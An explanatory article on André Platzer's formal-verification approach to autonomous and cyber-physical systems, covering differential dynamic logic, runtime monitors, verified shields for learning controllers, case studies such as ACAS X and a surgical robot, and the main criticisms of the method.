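# Criticisms and limits of André Platzer's provable-safety approach to autonomous systems

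## What does Platzer's method prove, and what does it assume?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the steps, that a model of a system has a stated property. André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), applies it to machines in which software controls physical motion. His group at KIT, Logic of Autonomous Dynamical Systems, lists robots, cars and aircraft on its website as typical subjects.

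In such machines a computer makes decisions in steps that interact with the continuous motion of the train or robot arm. Researchers call this a hybrid system. Platzer told Luke Muehlhauser in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) that an engineer who checks only that the software does not crash learns nothing about whether it sends the right commands, and that one who studies only the physics cannot predict the motion without knowing the commands. At the start of his doctorate, Platzer began to design differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. It adds differential equations for the physics to dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt introduced in the 1970s for ordinary programs. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from Platzer's group, builds and checks the proofs.

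### The water tank

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use an example small enough to follow by hand. A tank holds water at level x, which must never exceed a maximum m. A digital controller reads the level and sets the flow f, positive to fill and negative to drain. The water then runs at that rate until the controller acts again, at most ε seconds later. In dL the whole system takes three short lines:

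```
controller:     f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
plant:          t := 0; {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}
whole system:   (controller; plant)*
```

This is a hybrid program, a model that looks like code but is written for engineers to reason about rather than run. The controller comes first. In it, `f := *` gives f any real value, and the test after the question mark rules out values below −1 (the drain carries at most one litre per second) or above (m − x)/ε. The part in braces is the plant, the physical part of the model. Its equation x′ = f makes the level rise or fall at the chosen rate, and the clock t ensures that the controller runs again within ε seconds. The star at the end repeats the cycle any number of times.

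The upper limit on the flow comes from the delay. Once the controller has set f, nothing corrects it for up to ε seconds, and in that time the level can rise by f·ε. This rise must not exceed the free space, m − x, so f ≤ (m − x)/ε. If a tank has m = 1 and x = 0.5, and its controller acts at least every ε = 2 seconds, the largest permitted inflow is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Two seconds at that rate bring the level to exactly 1, where the limit is zero and the controller can only hold or drain. At a flow of 1, the water would reach the maximum after half a second and could keep rising for up to another second and a half before the controller acted again.

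### The safety formula and the invariant

Write α for one cycle of controller and plant. Mitsch and Platzer state the safety of the tank as an instance of a general pattern:

```
general:   φ → [α*] ψ
tank:      0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [α*] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)
```

Here φ describes the allowed starting states, ψ is the property to prove, and the square brackets mean "after every run". The formula means that every run that starts in a state satisfying φ and repeats the model α any number of times ends in a state satisfying ψ. A run may stop at any moment within a cycle, so the end states include every state along the way, and the tank cannot overflow even briefly between two decisions.

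The formula covers every possible run, including those with the worst choice of flow at the worst time, whereas a simulation follows only one. Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, point out that the free choices in a hybrid program carry no probabilities. A theorem has to hold for every choice, not just on average or nearly always.

Nobody can check infinitely many cycles one by one, so the proof goes by induction. It needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every control cycle preserves, and that implies the safety property. For the tank, 0 ≤ x ≤ m itself will do. The starting states satisfy it and it is the safety property, which leaves only the passage through a single cycle to prove. KeYmaera X takes the hybrid program apart rule by rule until no program remains. The test turns into an assumption about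 f, the differential equation turns into its solution x + f·t, and the rest is algebra:

```
if    0 ≤ x ≤ m,  −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε  and  x + f·t ≥ 0
then  0 ≤ x + f·t ≤ m
```

If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise. If f is positive, x + f·t is at most x + f·ε, which is at most m. Computers can settle statements of this kind automatically. Since one cycle cannot break the condition, no number of cycles can, so the guarantee has no time limit.

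Most equations of motion have no such closed-form solution, but proofs in dL can still cover them by using rules that work directly on rates of change. The simplest such rule in Platzer's tutorial slides, *Logic of Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, applies to a quantity that starts at zero or above. If its derivative is never negative while the system evolves, the quantity stays at zero or above.

All of this concerns the model, and even this small model rests on several assumptions. The equation x′ = f leaves out disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow. The controller also has to read x correctly and act on time. If the flow is 0.25 and three seconds pass between decisions instead of two, the level reaches 1.25 even though the controller followed its test.

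The constraint x ≥ 0 is easier to overlook. Mitsch and Platzer include it because a tank cannot hold a negative amount of water. But it also guarantees half of the safety property, because the level in the model can never go below zero, whatever the controller does. Kouskoulas and colleagues describe the tests in a hybrid program as removing executions from the analysis, and constraints on the plant work the same way. This is harmless if the removed executions cannot happen in the real system, but the theorem does not cover any that can.

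Mitsch and Platzer themselves note that the guarantee transfers to a real tank only if the tank behaves as the model allows. A controller still fits the model if it uses half the permitted inflow or acts more often than every ε seconds, but not if it acts less often.

### Where a learned controller fits

The tank proof covers every value of f that the controller is permitted to choose, which at x = 0.5 means anything from −1 to 0.25. An engineer can therefore use an unverified program to choose f, such as a neural network trained by trial and error, provided that the program's choices stay within the permitted range.

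*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) builds a learning algorithm on this idea. At each step, the learner looks for the best action among those the verified controller allows in the current state. Fulton and Platzer prove that the model's safety result carries over to the learner, during and after training, as long as the observed world fits the model. They see proof and learning as having separate roles, because a safety proof establishes which actions are safe but usually doesn't help find the most efficient one.

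There are two ways to keep the learner inside the set. The software can check each proposed action just before carrying it out and substitute a safe one if the check fails, or engineers can prove in advance that a particular network never leaves the set. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use the second method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. For the tank, this would mean proving that the network's output lies between −1 and (m − x)/ε for every level between 0 and m. That proof involves only the network's inputs and outputs, because the dL proof already covers the physics. The dL proof's guarantee then applies to the network for unlimited time.

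A train makes a more realistic case, and Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use one to introduce the method. The train, at position x and speed v, must stop before a point e. At least every T seconds the controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A, and it may accelerate only if

```
x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e
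```

The left side is the sum of the train's current position, the distance it covers during T seconds of acceleration, and its braking distance from the higher speed. With A and B both at 1 m/s², T at one second and a speed of 20 m/s (values chosen here for illustration), the train needs 241 metres of free track before it may accelerate. A learner can tune the driving for speed, energy use and passenger comfort, and the check overrides it when too little free track remains.

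The train also needs a less obvious invariant than the tank. The safety property x ≤ e does not work, because a train one metre short of e at 20 m/s satisfies it but is certain to overrun. Feng and colleagues use x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time if it brakes now.

### What the method found in a train model and a surgical robot

Platzer first saw a practical need for his logic in a train-braking problem. He told Muehlhauser that while he was designing the logic, someone showed him a model of the European Train Control System, a standard for keeping trains apart. The model's critical values, including the point at which to start braking, had been chosen based on a few simulations. The chosen braking point led to a collision when the speed rose slightly. Under the inequality above, with the same illustrative values, going from 20 to 22 m/s lengthens the required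 distance from 241 to 287 metres, so a fixed distance that works at one speed can fail at a slightly higher one.

Platzer tells the story of that mistake as a motive for the work and does not credit a dL proof with catching it. The proofs came later. In *European Train Control System* (2009), Platzer and Quesel used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to derive a necessary and sufficient condition on the braking point for safe driving, along with the other constraints that rule out collisions. They report that the official specification did not state these safety-critical constraints.

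An experimental surgical robot from Johns Hopkins University holds a tool jointly with the surgeon during operations at the base of the skull. Before the operation, the surgeon marks flat boundaries in space, and the robot resists when the tool comes near one. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, modelled the control algorithm in an extension of dL, and their analysis revealed two ways the tool could cross a boundary.

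One fault is that the software can respond too late. The robot slows the tool inside a buffer zone in front of each boundary, but its software can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and a fast enough tool can cross the whole buffer before then. Whether that happens in practice depends on the width of the buffer and the top speed the robot allows. The other fault is that where two boundaries meet at an acute angle, the correction for one can push the tool across the other. The designers had noticed an irregularity in their calculation for acute angles but weren't sure what practical effect it had. The attempt to prove the algorithm safe failed on this case and produced a counterexample. Kouskoulas and colleagues then designed a different damping rule and proved it safe for any number of boundaries, which no finite set of tests could have established.

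This is good evidence that proofs catch what testing misses, but it is weaker than it sounds. Platzer told Muehlhauser that the developers had followed best practice and scrutinised their controllers, and they had also tried the system in a procedure on a cadaver. But their experiments led them to replace the original damping rule, and the acute-angle fault is in the replacement, so the cadaver trial has little bearing on it. The timing fault hardly needed a proof. Kouskoulas and colleagues say it was evident once they had written the delay into the model, so part of the benefit came from having to model the system faithfully.

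### Four objections

The method's assumptions invite four objections:

- Models differ from reality. A theorem about x′ = f protects a real tank only while the water obeys the equation.
- The right property is hard to state. A controller that never opens a valve satisfies the tank's safety formula perfectly.
- Proofs need experts. In the summary of a $200,000 research grant that Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, published for the Future of Life Institute, Platzer's own project description concedes that analysing an aircraft collision-avoidance system took "non-negligible effort".
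- The method may not scale to large or learned systems. A tank has one state variable, and a neural network can have millions of parameters.

Researchers in formal methods raise most of these points themselves. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification (the formal statement of what is to be proved), modelling systems that learn, building computational tools that scale, and designing systems to be correct from the outset. It does not list human proof effort separately.

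Seshia and colleagues consider AI-based systems of every kind, a wider range than Platzer does. They ask how anyone could specify a module that tells pedestrians from other objects. They recommend specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring a minimum distance from every object. Platzer's proofs already work this way, since they constrain the train and leave the learner unspecified. But Seshia and colleagues also doubt that anyone can list all the variables in the environment that matter to a car in rush-hour traffic, and a dL proof about that car would have to start from such a list.

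## What happens when the real world does not match the model?

The first objection appears in Platzer's own work. Mitsch and Platzer write in the abstract of *ModelPlex* that a real system is guaranteed to have the properties they proved if it fits its verified model, but that otherwise "all bets are off." They expect every system to depart from its model somewhere. A valve can fail, a sensor can misread, and another driver can do something the model rules out. Engineers also simplify the physics on purpose, because a proof about a simple model is more useful than a failed proof about a complex one.

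Levitt had made a harsher version of the objection in 1999, arguing that robots working outdoors, on roads and in homes will routinely meet events that nobody modelled, and that halting each time would be impractical and even unsafe. Levitt concluded that such robots would need decision theory, which weighs the value of possible outcomes, in addition to controllers built around a fixed model. When Muehlhauser raised this with Platzer in 2014, Platzer agreed that robots face uncertainty but rejected the remedy. He replied that decision theory needs "even more models" to describe prior beliefs, how perception changes them, and the cost of each action.

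That reply addresses Levitt's remedy but not the premise. Adding a second kind of model does not help when an event appears in neither model, and a robot on a busy road still cannot always stop. For this case, Platzer's group offers ModelPlex, a method that derives provably correct arithmetic checks of whether a system still behaves like its verified model at runtime. If a check fails, a simple controller with its own safety proof takes over.

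### Checking the model while the system runs

Checking only the safety condition itself detects a problem too late. For the water tank, that condition is 0 ≤ x ≤ m, and by the time it fails the tank has overflowed. Ordinary software can often recover from a late check because it can stop, report an error and let other code handle it. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a physical system cannot turn back time and try something else.

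Checking the invariant is no better. For the tank, it is the same condition. For the train, the invariant is that the train can still stop before point e, so the check fails only when it is too late to do so. The invariant also doesn't show whether the real system still behaves like the model, since a half-full tank satisfies it even if a valve has just broken.

ModelPlex compares successive measurements instead. Write x for the water level at one measurement, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the level, the flow and the elapsed time at the next. The check is whether some run of the model could lead from the first measurement to the second. For the tank, it comes down to four lines of arithmetic:

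```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε       the controller chose a permitted flow
x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺            the level changed as the flow predicts
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε                the controller ran again in time
x ≥ 0  and  x⁺ ≥ 0        neither level is below zero
```

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in an allowed state and every pair of successive measurements passes, the system is safe at the latest measurement.

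KeYmaera X obtains these lines from a proof that it cannot finish. In dL, angle brackets mean "after at least one run", so the statement to prove is

```
⟨α*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

or in words, some run of the model ends in the measured values. Nobody can prove this in advance, since it is true for some measurements and false for others. The prover applies its rules anyway. It first replaces the repeated cycle with a single one, which makes the check stricter but keeps it sound. It then takes the program apart as in the safety proof, which here leaves a flow f and a duration T to be found. The measurements supply both, because f must be f⁺ and T must be t⁺. What remains is arithmetic that the prover cannot settle without numbers, and this remainder is the monitor. At runtime a computer fills in the numbers. If the formula comes out true, that completes the proof for the current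 run.

An engineer could write the formula for a tank by hand, but it is easy to make mistakes. For example, an engineer who sees the program line `t := 0` might check that t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the clock keeps running after the reset.

ModelPlex produces three monitors for different points in the cycle. The controller monitor runs after the controller chooses an action and before the action takes effect. For the tank, it mainly consists of the first line above. The model monitor evaluates the whole formula at the start of each cycle to test whether the last observed change fits the model. The prediction monitor tests whether the chosen action stays safe until the next cycle even if the physics deviates by a bounded amount. For the earlier tank with m = 1, x = 0.5 and ε = 2, if the level may rise up to 0.05 per second faster than the chosen flow, the largest permitted inflow drops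 from 0.25 to 0.2.

When a monitor check fails, the fallback controller takes over, which for the tank means opening the drain. This follows Simplex, an older design that switches between a highly reliable controller and an experimental one. Simplex reacts to timing faults and to commands that break the controller's specification, and Mitsch and Platzer add the check on the physics.

One simulation used the controller and model monitors together, with m = 1 and a controller that ran every two seconds. At t = 4 seconds the controller issued an unsafe command. The controller monitor caught it before it took effect, and the fallback drained the tank. At t = 12 a disturbance began adding 1/20 to the rate at which the level rose. The model monitor caught this at the next measurement, at t = 14, and the fallback again kept the tank safe. A controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance,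 because there was nothing wrong with the command.

In the two seconds before detection, however, the disturbance added 0.1 to the level, a tenth of the tank's capacity. The tank had room for this because the controller had just reduced its flow. If the controller had used the full permitted inflow, the level would have reached 1.1 before the model monitor ran again. Only a prediction monitor guards against this, and the simulation did not include one.

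### Where the guarantee stops

A prediction monitor needs a bound on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if that deviation can be arbitrarily large. Sensors report only at intervals, and between two readings the water could rise past the maximum and fall again unnoticed. Without a bound, the monitors still detect deviations when the sensors take a reading, but the fallback is only "best-effort mitigation".

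Somebody has to choose that bound, and a proof in dL cannot establish that the choice is right. Engineers can measure worn valves and small leaks and add a margin, but nobody has worked out a bound for Levitt's unmodelled events.

The 2018 paper makes the limit precise with two theorems about recovery. If the controller issues a bad command, the fallback replaces it before it has any physical effect, and the system stays within its invariant. The theorem about physical deviations is weaker because it assumes that the fallback takes over at the start of the violation, from the last good state, and that the physics follows the model from there. A real monitor detects the deviation one measurement later, when the physics has already deviated from the model.

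So the fallback's safety proof depends on the model that has just failed. In the same paper's aircraft example, the controlled aircraft can fly straight or enter a circular waiting pattern, while another aircraft flies straight at constant speed. The example partly answers Levitt, because it shows that a safe action need not mean stopping. But if the monitor's check fails because the other aircraft has started to turn, the proof that circling is safe no longer applies, even though circling may still be the best action.

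Monitors also depend on their sensors. Suppose the tank's sensor always reads 0.2 too low. Both levels in the formula are then off by the same amount, so the error cancels out of x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, and the model monitor keeps passing as long as the readings stay above zero. But the controller monitor overestimates the free space by 0.2, so the tank can overflow. Mitsch and Platzer extend ModelPlex to sensors with a known margin of error and to actuators that do not exactly carry out the controller's commands, as when wheels slip. They concede that sensors might not measure the quantities that determine whether the model is accurate. The monitor then has to infer them from how other quantities change over time.

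The opposite problem is false alarms. The tank formula demands that the level match the prediction exactly, which no real sensor will deliver, and Mitsch and Platzer expect such monitors to trigger the fallback "rather often". Engineers can reduce the alarms by writing the expected errors into the model. In an extended tank model the sensor may be wrong by up to u, the real inflow may exceed the commanded one by a factor of up to d, and the clock may run slow by a fraction of up to c. With xₛ for the measured level, the controller's upper limit becomes

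```
f ≤ (m − xₛ − u)·(1 − c)/(d·ε)
```

With u = 0.05, d = 1.1 and c = 0.1 (values chosen here for illustration), the largest inflow at a reading of 0.5 falls from 0.25 to about 0.18. Allowing for larger errors reduces false alarms but makes the system slower and more cautious.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, loosen the model monitor in another way. For a robot driving towards a wall, they require only that enough distance remains for the rest of the control cycle, which is all the safety proof needs, rather than that the measured distance match the predicted one. VeriPhy is mainly meant to close a different gap. A dL model calculates with exact real numbers, which a processor cannot do, so the software uses three theorem provers to carry the safety proof down to machine code. In a test on a small wheeled robot, a deliberately faulty controller sped up near an obstacle.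 The fallback engaged about 4.6 cm away, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare.

Even this chain of proofs assumes that the sensor readings are correct and that the environment behaves as the model allows. If the model monitor fails, Bohrer and colleagues cannot guarantee that any fallback is safe. The verified program then leaves its control loop and returns control to the user's unverified recovery code. Their account of simulations of such failures is inconsistent. They report in the text that the fallback kept the robot safe, but in the plot's caption they mention a collision caused by the environment.

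### Learning after the model has failed

Two early experiments gave a learning system a way to act when the world does not match the model. The first, justified speculative control, comes from a 2018 paper by Fulton and Platzer. The learner keeps to verified actions as long as the model monitor detects no mismatch. Once it detects one, the learner may try any action, because Fulton and Platzer reason that an inaccurate model no longer justifies ruling actions out.

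Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. With an accurate model and 1,000 training steps, the learned policy crashed from none of 12,848 starting states, while an ordinary learner crashed from 10,644. However, the first policy drove so cautiously that it lost the car ahead from 12,559 of those states. When they added random jumps in position that the model did not contain, with a probability of 5%, policies from training runs of different lengths crashed from between three and seven starting states. That is a good result for a learner outside its model, but it is only experimental, because the proof does not cover the actions the learner tries once the world departs from the model.

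A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidates, each with its own safety proof. The learner takes only actions that every remaining candidate allows, and it drops a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it. A refined version favors safe actions that help distinguish the candidates. In a cruise-control task where an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration, this method avoided all safety violations, while justified speculative control crashed 204 more times over 1,000 training episodes.

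The safety theorem requires at least one candidate model to be accurate, and there must always be at least one action that all the candidates allow. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include an accurate model but leaves fewer actions that they all allow. A designer can include one model in which a pedestrian stays on the pavement and another in which the pedestrian steps into the road, but the theorem gives no guarantee for an event that none of the models covers. If observations rule out every candidate, the published algorithm permits any action.

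### A test on real driving software

Platzer's group ran all of these experiments, using simple simulations and one small robot. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) independently tested the approach on Autoware, an open-source driving platform already used on real vehicles. Ishii adapted an existing dL model of a robot that steers towards waypoints, re-proved its properties in KeYmaera X, and wrote the monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex principle. The proof covers how closely the car keeps to its planned path and speed, but not collisions with other traffic.

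Ishii set 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and ran each in two simulators, a simple one and the more detailed AWSIM, which includes a physics engine. A script then cut the recordings into windows, each running from some point on the route until the car reached the waypoint it was aiming for when the window began. The results below are for a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

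| Share of windows | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Started outside the model's assumptions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Broke a condition later but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition later and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros are the most encouraging result in the table, and they held at every tolerance Ishii tried. They go slightly beyond the theorem, which establishes only that some sequence of control choices reaches the target. Autoware's own choices reached it whenever the conditions held.

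But the guarantee did not cover about 16% of the windows in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM. At a stricter position tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share of windows that met all conditions and reached the target fell to 63.9% and 43.7%. Loosening the tolerance to 0.8 metres raised it only to 84.9% and 80.7%, partly because about a tenth of the windows still started outside the model's assumptions. Some violations occurred because the car's acceleration exceeded the model's limit. Autoware's settings limit the controller's output to 1 m/s², and Ishii's model allowed for 1.5 m/s², but the logs contained values of up to 2.5 m/s².

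The percentages also leave out some of the worst runs. Because of planning or control failures, 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no logs, and Ishii excluded windows whose recordings stopped short of the target.

The script checked the recordings after the drives had ended, so no fallback took over. In about 1% of windows, the car broke a condition but still reached its target, and a live monitor would have interrupted it needlessly. It is unknown whether a fallback would have kept the car on its path in the windows where it missed the target. Ishii considers the monitor light enough to run during a drive but leaves its use for enforcing safety to future work.

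## Who makes sure that the right property is proved?

A system with a safety proof can still be unsafe, even when the model is accurate and no monitor fires. Suppose the water tank also feeds a sprinkler system and must never run dry, but its safety formula counts an empty tank as safe. KeYmaera X would accept the proof, and every runtime check would pass while the tank drained, because neither the model nor the property included the sprinklers.

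Platzer discussed this problem with Muehlhauser as one of validation, which means checking whether engineers built the right system. A dL proof settles only whether they built the system correctly, which is verification. Platzer conceded that his group might have formalised the wrong safety property.

He described two precautions. One is to prove mundane facts that nobody needs, to see whether the model behaves as expected. For the tank, an engineer might prove that the level can rise at all. The other, which he called deep assumption tracking, is to keep a careful record of every assumption behind every conclusion. In his experience, the assumptions people leave implicit tend to cause the most damage.

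Platzer's example was a ground robot. When his group changed its model from fixed obstacles to moving ones, the proof no longer worked until they added a limit on the obstacles' speed. A controller that others had written without proofs treated all obstacles as fixed and hit some of them. Platzer's group recommended allowing for movement, but the controller still had collisions because its designers had assumed that walls don't move and had forgotten that something can come round a corner at speed. The verified controller slowed down at corners and tended to avoid narrow doorways. This frustrated the postdocs who tried it, until the group realised that an obstacle could emerge from behind the door frame before the robot could stop.

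This method catches a missing assumption only if the proof fails without it. The robot in the model moves on a flat plane, so leaving out an assumption about staircases can't make the proof fail.

### Four meanings of "do not collide"

No robot can prevent every collision, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore call a robot safe if it is never to blame for a collision. They consider four ways of dividing the blame and prove a controller safe under each.

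| Property | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Obstacles never move |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while driving | Obstacles have a known top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | Obstacles also have a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time |
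| Passive orientation safety | It avoids everything it can see and can stop within the area it has seen | Visible obstacles have a known top speed, and unseen ones keep out of its way |

Static and passive safety require different amounts of free space. For example, a robot might drive at 1 m/s, accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², and make a decision at least every 0.05 seconds. Under static safety, it needs 0.60 metres of free space before it may accelerate. If people may approach at 1 m/s, passive safety requires 1.70 metres, because a person can walk 1.1 metres while the robot reacts and stops. (The paper's list of example distances gives 0.61 metres for both properties, but the formula in the proof gives 1.70 for passive safety.) If a person is one metre away and walking towards the robot, it may speed up under static safety but not under passive safety.

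Passive safety still lets the robot stop right in front of a cyclist who has no time to brake, because a collision doesn't count against the robot if it is stationary. Mitsch and colleagues call this going "kamikaze", and passive friendly safety forbids it. If people need half a second to react and then slow down at 1 m/s² (values chosen here for illustration), the robot must leave them another metre, for a total of 2.70 metres.

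Passive safety can force a robot to stop when something comes up close behind it, even if the robot could steer away. Passive orientation safety relaxes this requirement by letting the robot drive on and holding whatever hits it from behind responsible. This suits traffic in marked lanes, but two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow strip ahead can collide when their paths cross, even though neither has broken its guarantee.

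A theorem prover cannot determine which of these properties a hospital or warehouse should require. Each one shifts some of the risk between the robot and the people around it, so the choice belongs to those people as well as to operators and regulators.

### Getting somewhere

A robot that never moves is safe but useless, and a strict enough safety property can make a robot that does move useless too. With 0.25 metres of clearance in a doorway, the robot from the example above may drive at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 m/s if obstacles may approach at 1 m/s. Another robot in the paper, which has stronger brakes but a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and has to allow for obstacles moving at 2 m/s, is not allowed through the door at all.

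Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove liveness, the property that a system eventually reaches its goal. In the simplest case, the robot drives along an empty straight lane and has to stop in a region around a waypoint. They prove that at least one run reaches the region and that no run overshoots it. The region has to be large enough for the approach speed. At 1 m/s, the example robot needs a region longer than 0.55 metres.

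"At least one run" is a weak guarantee, because it means only that the controller can reach the goal. A second theorem adds a deadline and covers every run. If the robot starts at rest ten metres from the region, the deadline must be more than 12.05 seconds away: one second to speed up, ten to cover the distance, one to stop, and 0.05 for the delay.

Other traffic makes liveness much harder to prove, since an obstacle that can move freely can block every path the robot tries. In their liveness proof for a robot crossing an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. The safety proof for moving obstacles doesn't need this assumption, so it also covers a vehicle that stalls in the middle of the intersection. In that case the liveness proof no longer applies, and the robot might wait forever. Anyone who relies on both results has to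 keep track of two different sets of assumptions.

### The case of ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, an older system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Platzer told Muehlhauser that "no collisions ever" sounds like an obvious goal for such a system. But its designers also had to prevent unnecessary manoeuvres and decide how pilots and other aircraft would behave. He said that even after many years of skilled work on ACAS X, he had seen an "optimal" interim version that nobody would want.

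ACAS X chooses its advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", mainly from a huge table of scores. The designers computed the table to minimise the probability of a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and, with lower priority, the number of alerts. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) derives a safe region for each piece of advice. If the encounter starts in that region and the pilot follows the advice in any permitted way, no near collision can occur.

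The proof needs several assumptions:

- The system knows the position and velocity of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot begins to comply within a set time, typically five seconds, and changes vertical speed at a rate of at least a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

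The assumption about compliance can fail because a pilot who receives contradictory instructions cannot follow both. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, attribute a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control.

The 2015 study then compared the safe regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. If pilots took three seconds to react, the table gave advice outside the safe region at 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, even though safe advice was available. With no delay, the share was 2.4%. Some of the remaining points were encounters in which no advice could guarantee safety.

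In one of these counterexamples, two aircraft approach each other head-on, 4,000 feet apart. One is climbing, and the other is 1,200 feet higher and descending. Without intervention, they would pass through each other's altitude well before they met. But the lower aircraft's pilot gets an instruction from the table not to climb. The aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two nearly collide. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

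Most of the 15 billion counterexamples, however, came from the choice of property. The comparison had counted advice as safe only if the pilot could follow it forever, whereas ACAS X can revise its advice every second. In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues also counted advice as safe if a later instruction could correct it. For the same table, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply pilots responded.

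Even the smaller numbers include some harmless advice, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. The comparison also did not check the advice that ACAS X interpolates between the points in its table, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification. It still found faults that the designers could fix, even though the property itself had needed correcting.

Later work relaxed the assumption about straight flight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They prove that the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, whatever the other does within certain limits. These include a limit on the other aircraft's vertical acceleration, which they say is necessary because nobody can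 reliably escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the earlier ACAS X models, still lists the pilot's reaction time among the assumptions behind the models' safety.

### Objections to proving AI harmless

Platzer's theorems concern motion and distance. The best-known recent criticism of formal verification in AI safety is aimed at a much larger claim, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to use mathematical proof to control general AI and to protect the machines that it might misuse. They suggest, for example, that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans.

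In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, responds to the DNA proposal. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics add that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive such a proof. They argue that even with the rules, nobody could measure a human body in enough detail to apply them.

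Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. He also points out that each branch of engineering already has formal models backed by extensive experiments.

For the machines that Platzer studies, this is a good reply. The train controller is designed for proof, and it needs a few measured limits on braking and delay, not a complete theory of physics. The objection about missing rules still applies, but only in a weaker form, because engineers can leave out something that matters, like the obstacle behind the corner. The reply is much less convincing for the DNA machine. "The distance stays above zero" is already a formula, but however well engineers design the DNA machine, somebody has to define "harmful" as a formula, and nobody knows how to do that for every effect on a human body.

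Hatfield-Dodds also describes a chain from the property people want to the specification, then to the implementation, and finally to reality, with a substantial gap at each step. All of this applies to Platzer's work. His group has tools for the later gaps, such as runtime monitors and proofs that extend down to machine code. The first gap, between the desired property and the specification, still depends on human judgement, and the robots and ACAS X show that it can be wide even for something as simple as a collision.

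Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. This objection is weaker against Platzer's proofs than against a proof about DNA, because flight tests can measure whether pilots react within five seconds, but no comparable test could establish that a model of human biology is complete enough.

Hatfield-Dodds likes using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety, because people will keep using machine learning where it outperforms explicit software, and a tool that only recommends actions becomes an agent once somebody runs it in a loop. This argument is directed at people who would build verified tools instead of general AI. Platzer does not suggest that; he leaves the learned component in place and limits what it can do physically. Such a proof can show that a delivery robot won't run into anyone, but it can't show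 that the parcel's contents are safe.

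## How much expert work do the proofs need, and do they scale to neural networks?

The safety proof for the water tank takes 38 steps. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer list it next to four larger proofs from earlier work by Platzer's group:

| Model | Variables and other symbols | Proof steps | Equations of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 5 | 38 | Solvable |
| European Train Control System | 16 | 193 | Solvable |
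| Car obeying speed limits | 9 | 410 | Solvable |
| Cruise control | 11 | 969 | Solvable |
| Ground robot | 14 | 3,350 | Not solvable |

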